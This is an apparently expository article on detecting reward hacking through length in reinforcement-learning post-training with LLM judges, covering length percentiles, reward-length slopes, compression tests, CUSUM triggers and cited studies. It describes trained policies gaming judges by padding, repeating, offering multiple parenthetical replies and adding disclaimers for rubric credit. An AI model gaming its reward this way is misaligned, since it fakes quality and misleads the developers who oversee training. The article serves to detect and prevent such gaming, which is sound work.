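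The judge's scores rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy reasoned before answering, but the policy's lines became less like human speech. One was an implausibly long monologue full of repetition and side issues. Others copied earlier lines or offered several alternative replies in parentheses, which raises the chance that one of them matches. Two human annotators compared lines from each policy with the real ones. Lines from the policies trained with the judge never won, whereas the original model's lines had won 36.5% of the time.

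Gandhi and colleagues tried adding a length-based reward, but the policy then learned other exploits. They give examples of long outputs without reporting average lengths, so the study shows that this behaviour occurred but not how much of the higher reward came from length.

### Why a judge can pass an offline test and still fail

Gandhi and colleagues had tested their small judge against a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, before training. On both scores they used, Claude's ratings correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on 50 examples, and the small judge's ratings correlated above 0.5 with Claude's on 100 examples. This was a weak check, since two correlations of 0.5 do not guarantee any agreement between the small judge and people. Even a much stricter test could have missed the problem, because the policy had not yet learned to write the monologues that the judge would overrate.

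In the worked example, the optimal policy's average answer is 800 tokens, or four standard deviations, longer than the reference policy's. Only about 3 in 100,000 reference answers are that long, so a test set of 1,000 of them would probably contain none. The judge could score every test answer correctly and still be badly wrong about the answers the policy eventually writes.

The judge's own training data may have the same gap. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in that data, and superficial features can then dominate the score. In related work from 2023, Shen and colleagues argued that if length and quality are correlated in both the training and the test data, a scalar reward model that relies on length can do almost perfectly on the test and then mislead the policy.

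Average accuracy also hides the direction of a judge's mistakes. Two judges that each choose the wrong answer in 15% of pairs would get the same score on an offline test that reports only accuracy, even if one errs at random and the other errs because it prefers longer answers. The random mistakes would partly cancel out over many prompts, while the length-driven ones would keep pushing the policy towards longer answers.

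Raychev and colleagues compared offline accuracy with training results for GenRMs that judge creative writing, though they did not examine length. Some judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used each judge to train policies by comparing pairs of stories that the policies wrote during training. In seven of eight comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the reference judge.

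More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at an earlier stage, with 79.2% accuracy, than at a later stage, with 82.3%.

These rankings depend on the reference judge, which is also a trained model. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the story from the policy trained with verdict-only judges in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the result. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

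But the stories show how far a policy can move from the data used to test its judge. In one setting, 94% of the trained policy's stories opened with the same line. Human writers would not produce such a collection, so testing the judge on their stories could not show how it would respond to one.

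## Measuring whether growth in length is exploiting the reward model

Offline tests can miss kinds of answers that a policy has not yet learned to write, so developers also need evidence from the training run. A rising average length does not by itself show exploitation, because answers can grow just as much when the reward comes from an answer key, which gives no credit for length.

### Useful reasoning and accidental correlations

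In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems for 100 steps of GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. One run used the answer key and another used random rewards. Two more used judges that did not see the key and estimated the probability that a final answer was correct. Both judges were built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. The "decision judge" took this probability from an extra output layer trained for making decisions, while the "softmax judge" took it from the language model's ordinary next-token probabilities. Neither judge wrote any text, so both are closer to scalar reward models than to GenRMs.

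| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Mean length (tokens) | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 | 1,159 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 | 1,185 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 856 | 1,134 |
| Decision judge | 76.8% | 1,056 | 1,375 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 | 1,364 |

The last column is the mean length divided by the accuracy. Outputs grew by the same amount, about a quarter, with the decision judge and with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor conclude that the policy was learning to reason at greater length, not exploiting the judge.

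That conclusion is plausible, but the extra length may not have been useful. The policy trained with the softmax judge gained 3.3 points of accuracy with almost no growth in length. The policy trained with the decision judge scored 1.3 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so the experiment can't show whether the additional 200 tokens helped.

Training can lengthen outputs without any benefit if correct answers merely happen to be longer. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, derived a simple condition for this. An answer of $L_i$ tokens contains $L_i - 1$ tokens that continue the text and one that ends it. Reinforcing the former tends to lengthen future answers, and reinforcing the latter tends to shorten them. All the tokens share the advantage $A_i$, so the net pressure on length in a group of $N$ answers is

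$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(L_i-1)A_i - A_i\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i L_i$$

The remaining term, $-2\sum A_i$, vanishes because group-relative advantages sum to zero. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a share $\mu$ of the answers is correct, this becomes

$$\Phi = N\sigma\,(L_{\text{cor}} - L_{\text{inc}}), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ are the average lengths of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and average 1,200 tokens, while the wrong ones average 1,000. The pressure is 8 × 0.5 × 200 = 800, so outputs should lengthen. If the correct answers were the shorter ones by the same margin, it would be −800. The number indicates direction better than size, because the formula ignores how close the policy was to stopping at each point.

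Han and colleagues infer that a policy cannot exploit length under these conditions, since longer answers get more reward only if they are correct more often. But the formula does not require length to cause correctness. A policy may write more when it sets out a problem carefully, and training will then reinforce both the care and any wordiness that comes with it.

The same reasoning extends to a judge. Write the reward as $r = c + e$, where $c$ is true correctness and $e$ is the judge's error. Then

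$$\Phi = \frac{N}{s_r}\big[\mathrm{cov}(c,L) + \mathrm{cov}(e,L)\big]$$

where $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the covariances compare answers to the same prompt. The first covariance would exist with a perfect judge too. The second is positive when the judge's errors favour longer answers, and it is what a monitor for length exploitation needs to detect.

### Loss aggregation

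*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, identifies the way training software averages the loss over tokens as another cause of growth in length that does not depend on the judge. The original GRPO weights every answer equally (per-answer averaging), while *DAPO* and MiniMax's CISPO weight every token equally (token-mean averaging).

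According to Verma, token-mean averaging encourages long outputs because long answers dominate the update. Verma recommends per-answer averaging if length rises while accuracy stays flat, and writes that the variant Dr. GRPO was designed to remove this length bias. However, Agnihotri and Kapoor, who used Dr. GRPO, describe it as having no length normalisation, which means it does not divide an answer's loss by its length, as Verma recommends doing.

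If two wrong answers of 500 and 1,500 tokens each have an advantage of −1, per-answer averaging gives each token of the longer answer a third of the penalty it gives each token of the shorter one, because it divides by the answer's own length. Verma attributes this smaller per-token penalty to token-mean averaging, but token-mean averaging gives every token the same penalty, so the longer answer has three times the total weight.

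Now put these two answers in a group with two correct ones of 1,000 tokens each. Correct and wrong answers have the same average length, so under token-mean averaging the pressure $\Phi$ is zero. Under per-answer averaging, the same calculation gives

$$\Phi_{\text{per answer}} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

which is positive here. Training penalises stopping at 500 tokens more than stopping at 1,500, so outputs tend to grow. If the correct answers varied in length and the wrong ones did not, the pressure would be negative.

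So neither method is neutral in every case. Verma's more general advice to find out which method the training software uses still holds. A developer who suspects that loss aggregation is affecting length can continue training twice from the same checkpoint, once with each method, and compare the response lengths.

### When the reward formula pays for length

Training with an unbiased judge can also lead to long outputs if the recipe uses the judge's verdicts badly. In Han and colleagues' method, a generative judge compares a solution with a reference and identifies the first mistake. Tokens before the mistake receive a higher advantage than tokens after it. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much credit the correct opening of a wrong solution receives. At $\lambda = 0$ the opening gets no positive credit of its own, and at $\lambda = 1$ it gets the same credit per token as a fully correct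 solution.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with different settings:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 made outputs 30% longer and lowered accuracy. The judge was instructed not to mark unnecessary or verbose steps as mistakes. A policy could therefore add harmless steps before its first error and earn credit for all of them, even though the judge was following its instructions.

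Han and colleagues show that their method lengthens outputs when

$$\frac{L_{\text{cor}}}{L_{\text{inc}}} > 1 - s\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\right)$$

where $s$ is the average share of a wrong solution that comes before its first mistake. If half the solutions are correct and mistakes typically occur halfway through, the threshold is 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$ and zero at $\lambda = 1$. With the higher setting, the pressure is towards longer outputs no matter how short the correct solutions are. The researchers chose $\lambda = 0$ and counted any solution that hit the output limit as wrong from its first token.

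### Growth under every judge

The cause of growth in length can remain unclear even after a large experiment. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with many generative judges, which decided whether answers met a rubric's criteria. One set of runs used PRBench, a collection of legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics. The runs used GRPO with no effective KL penalty and a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer.

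Answers grew longer whichever PRBench judge was used. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900 on both. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the length limit. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot tell useful elaboration from exploitation, and they did not test specifically for reward hacking.

Since the growth occurred with every judge, a peculiarity of one judge cannot explain it. The runs had the same kind of rubric, the same length limit and no KL penalty, any of which may have contributed. The judges may also have shared a bias. A more accurate judge did not prevent the problem. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with stronger reference models on 90% of financial criteria, yet the share of truncated answers in its run rose from 9% to 96%. The policy trained with this judge scored 0.38 on financial questions,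 while policies trained with several other judges scored 0.45 or 0.46. Truncation may have lowered its score.

The trained policies' scores don't show whether the extra text was useful. The held-out judges that assigned the scores used the same rubrics as the training judges, so any advantage the rubrics give to long answers would remain.

Training can also fail by making responses too short. When Plesner and colleagues trained the smallest policy on medical questions with a weak judge, LFM2 24B, average length fell from 808 tokens to about one. A monitor that checks only for growth would not have detected this.

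### Length percentiles

Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints of a policy trained with a GenRM on questions with known answers. From the earlier checkpoint to the later one, average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and average length from 800 to 1,300 tokens, while accuracy stays at 0.62. The GenRM appears to be rewarding length, but the developer needs several measures to rule out other explanations.

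The easiest measures to collect are the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of output length, along with the share of outputs that hit the limit. Training software already counts tokens, so these take almost no extra work. They help distinguish changes that produce the same average. The average rises by 500 tokens if every answer grows by 500, but also if one answer in twenty grows by 10,000 because the policy sometimes fails to stop. The median would rise by 500 only in the first case.

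The developer should use the same prompts at both checkpoints, since a harder batch can raise the average length by itself. It also helps to measure the length of reasoning traces and final answers separately, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Nano.

A change in length can be an early sign of a training problem. In Verma's experiments with a search agent, which used programmatic rewards, the number of steps the agent took per task became erratic about fifteen training steps before the reward fell. Exploitation of a reward model is harder to notice from the reward alone, because the reward rises.

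Length percentiles cannot show why outputs grew, and they become uninformative near the output limit. The PRBench runs averaged 4,900 tokens, but this gives little indication of how much the policies would have written without the limit. Truncation can also make useful reasoning look useless, because a solution cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment on AIME 2024, the share of truncated outputs rose from 37% to 64% with the answer key.

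### Tokens per correct answer

This measure relates length to results:

$$T = \frac{\text{total tokens}}{\text{number of correct answers}} = \frac{\text{mean length}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

In the example, the policy's output length per correct answer rises by 63%, from 800 / 0.62 ≈ 1,290 to 1,300 / 0.62 ≈ 2,097. On tasks with an automatic checker, computing this measure requires little beyond generating the answers.

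An increase in tokens per correct answer does not prove exploitation, since useful reasoning also takes tokens. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's answer-key run, tokens per correct answer rose by 18% even though no judge was involved. A developer can also calculate how many extra tokens each additional correct answer took. The answer-key run used 212 more tokens per problem and solved about 47 more problems per thousand, or roughly 4,500 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. In the example, the extra tokens produced no additional correct answers.

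This conclusion depends on accuracy really being flat. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 62%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a real improvement of three points could easily go unnoticed. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the same checkpoint twice, with four answers to each of 500 problems, and measured accuracies of 74.9% and 73.9%.

Essays have no correct answers to count. A developer could instead count the essays that a held-out judge rates as acceptable, but the result would depend on how length affects that judge's ratings.

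### The slope of reward on length

The within-prompt slope estimates how much more reward an answer receives for each extra token, compared with other answers to the same prompt:

$$b_r = \frac{\sum_q\sum_i (L_{qi}-\bar L_q)(r_{qi}-\bar r_q)}{\sum_q\sum_i (L_{qi}-\bar L_q)^2}$$

Here $\bar L_q$ and $\bar r_q$ are the average length and reward for prompt $q$. GRPO already generates and scores several answers per prompt, so the slope requires no extra calls to the judge. Difficult questions may get long answers and low scores, which could hide a preference for length if the prompts were pooled without subtracting these averages.

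If the slope in the example is 0.0002 per token, 500 extra tokens predict a reward increase of 0.10, which is the entire gain. The policy may have raised its reward just by writing longer answers, which the judge already scored highly. Singhal and colleagues instead compared answers of similar length from before and after training, a method that works even if the relationship between length and reward is not linear.

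A positive slope can reflect merit, because longer answers may also be better. Where correctness is known, the developer can calculate the same slope for correctness, $b_c$, and subtract it:

$$b_e = b_r - b_c$$

Subtracting the correctness slope $b_c$ from the reward slope $b_r$ gives the slope of the judge's error. If longer answers are correct more often, $b_c$ is positive and accounts for some or all of $b_r$. If $b_c$ is near zero while $b_r$ is 0.0002, the judge is giving too much reward for length or for something that accompanies it.

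The slopes need recalculating as training proceeds. At the first checkpoint, long answers may be correct more often because the policy writes them only when there is more to say. That relationship can disappear once the policy always writes long answers. A slope fitted to the old answers would then make the new ones look better than they are. The measure also provides little information when all the answers to a prompt have similar lengths, which may happen once the policy has learned to pad everything.

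### The gap between reward and correctness

For questions with known answers, the developer can compare average reward with average correctness:

$$g = \bar r - \bar c$$

In the example, the gap moves from 0.55 − 0.62 = −0.07 to 0.65 − 0.62 = +0.03. An alarm based only on the later value would register a small excess of reward over accuracy. The change of 0.10 is more informative because it shows that none of the increase in reward came from better accuracy. If the judge's scores are not meant as probabilities, only the change in the gap means much.

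Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked this gap throughout training by checking all 25,600 answers from each run against the answer key. The result of this check affected the reward only in the answer-key run. For all 100 steps, the decision judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy, and the softmax judge's stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below. Neither judge's average reward drifted upward relative to true accuracy as the policy changed, which is good evidence against reward hacking in these runs.

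Calibration error is computed by grouping answers by predicted probability, comparing the average prediction in each group with the share of answers that are correct, and averaging the differences. It was 0.074 for the decision judge and 0.141 for the softmax judge. Calibration error can reveal mistakes that cancel out in the overall gap, such as when a judge overrates poor answers and underrates good ones.

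The gap does not show whether length caused the excess reward. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems it usually failed. The decision judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Yet average length on MATH500 hardly changed, from 837 tokens before training to 833 after, and longer wrong answers tended to receive lower rewards. The judge was overconfident on hard problems, but the policy was not exploiting a preference for length.

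These results come from one small policy on mathematics alone, with one random seed per run and judges much larger than the policy. The gap is easy to track on other tasks with known answers, but a steady gap in mathematics is weak evidence about essays. The decision judge's reliability varied even between checkable tasks. With a calibration fitted on mathematics, its error on a fixed set of answers was 0.048 for mathematics and 0.142 for programming.

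### Disagreement with a held-out judge

Where no answer key exists, a held-out judge can score a sample of the policy's outputs. Scores from two judges may use different scales, so it is often easier to compare their preferences. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, the developer can calculate

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs on which the judges disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad S = \frac{\text{disagreements where the training judge prefers the longer answer}}{\text{all disagreements}}$$

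Suppose the judges disagree on 50 of 200 pairs and the training judge prefers the longer answer in 40 of those. Then $D$ is 25% and $S$ is 80%. If length played no part in the disagreements, $S$ should be near 50%.

Plesner and colleagues found that pairs of three frontier models agreed on medical criteria between 84% and 91% of the time. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and a rise in $D$ from its starting level is more informative than any single value. Strong judges can also be expensive. In the same study, grading 1,000 tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open-weight Gemma 4 26B. Scoring 100 outputs at each checkpoint is affordable with either model, but scoring every training output with the stronger one may not be.

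*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) used two held-out language models as judges to classify changes between checkpoints. The experiment trained small policies, about the size of GPT-2, with a learned scalar reward model. Both judges rated the same outputs for helpfulness from 1 to 10. A change counted as reward hacking if the training reward rose while the main judge's rating fell, and as optimisation collapse if both fell. Abahana labelled changes separately when the two judges' ratings moved in opposite directions, because an apparent improvement might then depend on the choice of judge.

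In 3 of 12 settings, no pair of checkpoints met the criterion for reward hacking on average, but some individual prompts did. Averages can hide padding in the same way, for instance if a policy pads the letters it writes while its technical answers improve.

But individual prompts are also noisy. In the run with the most reward hacking, Abahana found 37 cases of it among 256 changes. The reward and the main judge's rating both moved in 120 of those changes. If they had moved independently, about 34 cases would have met the definition by chance. The method counted even tiny movements, so many of the cases may be ordinary variation. Scoring each output several times and ignoring small changes would make the measure more reliable.

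A held-out judge is least useful when it shares the training judge's bias. Both may then prefer the longer answer, so $D$ will stay low while the policy pads its outputs. Using a judge from a different model family or with different instructions may help. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their judges' preference reversed without the rubric.

### Padding and compression tests

All the measures so far rely on the lengths that the policy happened to produce. A paired test changes the length deliberately. The developer takes an answer from the current policy, makes a longer or shorter version with the same content, and has the training judge score both:

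$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i,y_i^{\text{long}})-r(x_i,y_i^{\text{short}})}{L_i^{\text{long}}-L_i^{\text{short}}}$$

The result is the average reward for each extra token that adds no content. In the example, the developer could compress 300 of the later checkpoint's answers from about 1,300 tokens to 800. If their average reward falls by 0.10, then $d$ is 0.0002, which matches the within-prompt slope and suggests that length itself earned the extra reward. If the scores hardly change, something correlated with length probably explains the slope.

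Besides changing the length, the rewriting model might make the prose clearer, remove a useful qualification or introduce an error. A second rewrite that keeps the original length can serve as a control. If its score also falls by 0.10, the drop comes from the rewriting rather than the change in length. People should read a sample of the pairs to check that the rewrites preserve the content. With the control, testing 300 answers requires 600 rewrites and at least 600 new scores, so developers may prefer to run the test only at selected checkpoints.

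Compressing the policy's own answers is usually a more informative test than adding filler to short ones. A judge may detect crude filler but still reward the more fluent padding the policy has learned to write. The test has to use recent outputs because the way the policy pads its answers can change during training.

Paired tests keep the content fixed, so they can miss a policy that gains reward by adding content of little value. The medical policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' study learned to include many more safety disclaimers. A careful rewrite would preserve those disclaimers, so the judge might score the two versions equally even though the policy had lengthened its responses to earn rubric credit. To detect this kind of growth, a held-out judge or a person must decide whether the added material helps the reader.

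Compressing a reasoning trace can interfere with the evidence for its answer, so it may be better to have the policy solve the same problems again with a smaller token limit. If accuracy falls even though the policy has room to finish its answers, the longer reasoning was probably useful.

### Matching causes to measures

Several causes can operate at once, so a developer may find more than one of these patterns in the same run.

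| Cause of growth | What the measures should show | What separates it from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Longer outputs in training batches | Length percentiles stay the same on a fixed set of prompts |
| Failure to stop | Higher 99th percentile and more truncation | The median hardly changes |
| Useful extra reasoning | Higher accuracy and a steady gap between reward and correctness | Accuracy falls when the policy has to reason more briefly |
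| Correct answers that happen to be longer | Similar slopes for reward and correctness | Growth also occurs with an answer key, but briefer reasoning does not reduce accuracy |
| Loss aggregation | A steady gap and no reward for padding | Growth changes when the developer switches averaging methods |
| A reward formula that pays for length | More tokens per correct answer | Padding raises the total credit but does not change the judge's verdict |
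| Rubric credit for content of little value | Higher reward and more criteria met | A held-out judge working without the rubric finds no improvement |
| The judge's length bias | A rising gap, a steeper slope for reward than for correctness, and disagreements in which the training judge favours longer answers | Padding raises the judge's score and compression lowers it, while rewriting at the same length does neither |

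## Deciding when to intervene

Every measure of length exploitation fluctuates from one check to the next, even in a healthy run. Deciding when to intervene therefore requires a trigger, a rule for when a change is large or lasting enough to act on. MiniMax published no trigger for M1, but there are several in statistics and in other studies.

### From a noisy measure to a decision

Suppose a developer has the policy answer the same 300 prompts every ten training steps and records the average response length. The first 20 checks can serve as a baseline. If those 20 averages have a mean of 800 tokens and a standard deviation of 25, a later average of 820 is within normal variation, but 900 is unusual because it is four standard deviations above the baseline mean.

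The developer then chooses a window, the number of recent checks to average. Averaging four independent checks halves the random variation, but a sudden change takes four checks to show up in full. The threshold sets how far above the baseline the average must rise, and persistence sets how many checks in a row it must stay there.

Repeated checking makes false alarms likely. If a healthy run crosses the threshold in 5% of checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Requiring two crossings in a row cuts the expected number of false alarms from 5 to about 0.25. The improvement is smaller in practice because successive checkpoints are similar and tend to have similar errors.

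A false alarm wastes computation and may lead the developer to alter a sound judge. A late alarm gives the policy more time to learn padding, and leaves more training to undo. Let $C_F$ be the cost of acting needlessly, $C_L$ the cost of failing to act in time, and $p$ the probability that the policy is exploiting length. Acting is cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_L}$$

If an unnecessary pause wastes one hour of computation and a missed problem wastes 19, pausing makes sense once the probability of a problem, $p$, exceeds 5%. A response that would waste 19 hours if unnecessary makes sense only when $p$ exceeds 50%. Mild responses can therefore have lower thresholds than drastic ones.

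Research definitions of when reward hacking begins are often too lenient for deciding when to intervene. *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting reward hacking before training, dates the onset to the first step at which half of the sampled outputs show it, but a developer would want to know much sooner.

### Why a trigger needs both length and quality

Length exploitation combines two signs: the policy earns more reward by writing more, and quality does not improve. An alarm based on length alone can interrupt useful progress, as it would have in M1's training. If the alarm tracked only quality, it would also fire when learning stalled for reasons that recalibrating the reward model would not fix, such as a learning rate that is too low or remaining problems that are too hard.

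The length signal should also show that the judge is rewarding the growth in length. One way is to multiply the growth by the within-prompt slope of reward on length. If the slope is near zero, the product will be too, and the outputs are probably growing for another reason.

Requiring both signs has drawbacks. If a policy improves while also padding its answers, the padding goes undetected until the improvement stops. Quality can also appear to stall because the measurement is too imprecise to show a small gain.

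Both signs must also be measured over the same stretch of training. Suppose outputs grow longer for 200 steps, which improves their quality, and then length and quality both level off. A trigger that compares length with the start of the run, but quality with the previous check, would raise a false alarm.

### CUSUM

A small but lasting change may never cross a threshold set for single checks. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, detects such changes by adding up deviations from the baseline:

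$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h$$

Here $x_t$ is the measure at check $t$, in standard deviations above the baseline mean. The sum starts at zero. The allowance $k$ is subtracted at every check, so in a healthy run, where $x_t$ averages zero, the sum keeps falling back to zero.

Suppose the measure rises by one standard deviation and stays there, so that $x = 1$ at every check, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$. The sum grows by 0.5 at each check. It equals $h$ at the eighth check and exceeds it at the ninth, which raises the alarm. A rule that required a single value three standard deviations above the baseline would never have raised it.

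CUSUM is a standard statistical method from industrial quality control, and iTeh Standards' *Control charts* summarises a published standard for it. MiniMax did not report using it. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift that the user wants to detect. The choice of $h$ then trades false alarms against delay. For independent, normally distributed measurements and $k = 0.5$, a common approximation gives these averages:

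| $h$ | Checks before a false alarm | Checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 120 | about 6 |
| 4 | about 340 | about 8 |
| 5 | about 940 | about 10 |

Individual runs vary widely around such averages. In an example from the software company SigmaXL, a false alarm occurs after 370 checks on average, but half the time it occurs within about 255.

Training data also do not fully meet the assumptions. Successive checkpoints are correlated, which usually causes more false alarms. The baseline mean is uncertain too. With 20 independent checks, its standard error is 0.22 standard deviations, nearly half the allowance $k$.

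### Stopping after consecutive declines

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule for cloud platforms that run many training jobs. The rule stops a job when its score on a held-out evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

The researchers simulated the jobs by generating artificial score curves, without using a policy or reward model. In the main test, 80% of the 200 jobs represented reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 60% of those, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell, imitating reward hacking. In the other 40%, it kept rising, apart from noise.

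The rule stopped 99.3% of the hacking jobs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. An alternative rule, which stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off, ended only 38.3% of the hacking jobs and 24.7% of the healthy ones.

These results depended on the settings. Requiring only one decline stopped 127 jobs, although only about 96 were hacking. Requiring four stopped 2, probably because evaluating each job every 15% of the way through training left few checks after the peak. Evaluating every 5% saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.12, the share of healthy jobs stopped rose from zero to 14%, and the share of hacking jobs caught fell from 100% to 70%.

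The simulation also left out flat quality, which matters for length bias. If quality is flat and the noise is independent, three successive scores are equally likely to fall in any of six orders, so the chance of two declines in a row is one in six. The rule would therefore soon stop a healthy job that had levelled off. It would also stop a policy that padded its answers without making them worse, but only by chance.

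### Outliers in a reward model's representation

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested an intervention trigger on real policies. Their scalar reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. InfoRM is trained to keep information that predicts human preferences in this vector and discard the rest.

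The monitor compares the vector $s$ of a new answer with those of answers written before reinforcement learning, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original answers varied little. If the original vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least this large. An answer is an outlier if that probability is below a cutoff such as 1%. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers that are outliers.

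With ordinary scalar reward models, MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. Miao and colleagues then used it to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. On two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the policy stopped early had a higher win rate against the original model than either a policy trained without early stopping or one trained with a KL penalty. The researchers do not state the MOP value at which they stopped, so another developer could not copy the rule.

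The method also depends on InfoRM, because outliers in the internal representation of an ordinary scalar reward model did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. A developer who trains with a GenRM would therefore need to build InfoRM as a separate monitor. MOP also needs to be used with a measure of quality, because a large distance shows that an answer is unusual, and it may be unusual because the policy has learned something useful.

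### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

Rewards can also shift because the judge has changed, for example after recalibration or an update by its provider. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a test to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in what it scores. The test is designed for monitoring finished products scored by a prompted language model, not for reinforcement learning.

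The test relies on anchors, a fixed set of answers with human scores. The current judge keeps re-scoring them, and since neither the answers nor the human scores ever change, only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the human ones. Li tracks this gap with a betting scheme:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i(q-g_i)\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the latest gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $q$ is its average at the start. The stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier results. The wealth $W$ starts at 1 and tends to grow if the judge has become harsher; a second bet with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge. If the judge has not changed, each factor averages 1, so no betting strategy gains on average. The probability that $W$ ever reaches a value $c$ is then at most $1/c$, however often it is checked, which makes the test "anytime-valid".

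Li ran ten bets, one for each direction on each of five scoring criteria, and set the alarm at 100, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

A second monitor tracks the product's scores. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the change is attributed to the product. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product monitor does, the change is attributed to the judge.

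Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chat answers, with 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five answers. When a newer model replaced the judge, the test identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers. In another 120 runs, the judge received a stricter prompt, and in half of these the product also really declined. The test was right in 110 of the 120. On summaries, the corresponding results were 50 of 60 and 120 of 120. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every twenty answers, the test was unreliable and wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

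In reinforcement learning, anchors could show how far a recalibration has moved the judge's scores. They would not reveal length exploitation by themselves, because an unchanged judge gives the old anchors the same scores as before and makes its errors on the new answers that the policy has learned to write.

### Responses in order of severity

The mildest response is to log the alarm and keep training. Pausing leaves hardware idle but gives people time to read recent outputs and run a compression test, which checks whether the judge gives lower scores to shorter versions of the same answers.

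If the test confirms the problem, the developer can roll back to a checkpoint saved before the change, not just before the alarm. With CUSUM, the last check at which the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began. In the worked example, that was nine checks before the alarm. Rolling back does not alter the reward, so the policy may learn to pad again.

Lowering the weight of judged tasks reduces the incentive to write longer answers, but also slows learning on those tasks. In a run like M1's, where most tasks had checkable answers, a developer could temporarily reduce the judged ones and continue with mathematics and code.

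Recalibration addresses the cause of length bias, but it also changes what the policy is learning to do. Rewards from before and after can't be compared directly, the baseline period has to start again, and a poor correction can introduce a new bias.

### A complete trigger

The following rule combines these elements. Its settings are illustrative, and no study has tested it as a whole.

```
ref = average length and quality over the first 20 checks
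sd  = standard deviation of slope * (length - ref.length) in those checks
S = 0;  confirmed = 0

every 10 training steps, on a fixed set of prompts:
    measure length, slope of reward on length, held-out quality
    log all three
    Q = average quality over the last 3 checks

    if Q is clearly above ref.quality:      # useful progress
        ref = (current length, Q);  S = 0
    else:
        x = slope * (length - ref.length) / sd
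        S = max(0, S + x - 0.5)

    if S > 4:
        pause training
        if a compression test shows that the judge pays for length:
            confirmed = confirmed + 1
            roll back to the last checkpoint where S was 0
            if confirmed == 1: halve the weight of judged tasks
            else: recalibrate the judge and collect a new baseline
        else:
            look for another cause
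        S = 2;  resume training
```

"Clearly above" could mean more than two standard errors above. Whenever quality passes that threshold, the rule resets its reference length to the current length, so it never counts growth that came with an improvement.

Suppose the slope is 0.0002 and `sd` is 0.01. A lasting increase of 50 tokens with no gain in quality gives $x = 1$ and triggers the alarm at the ninth check, after 90 training steps. An increase of 500 tokens gives $x = 10$ and triggers the alarm immediately.

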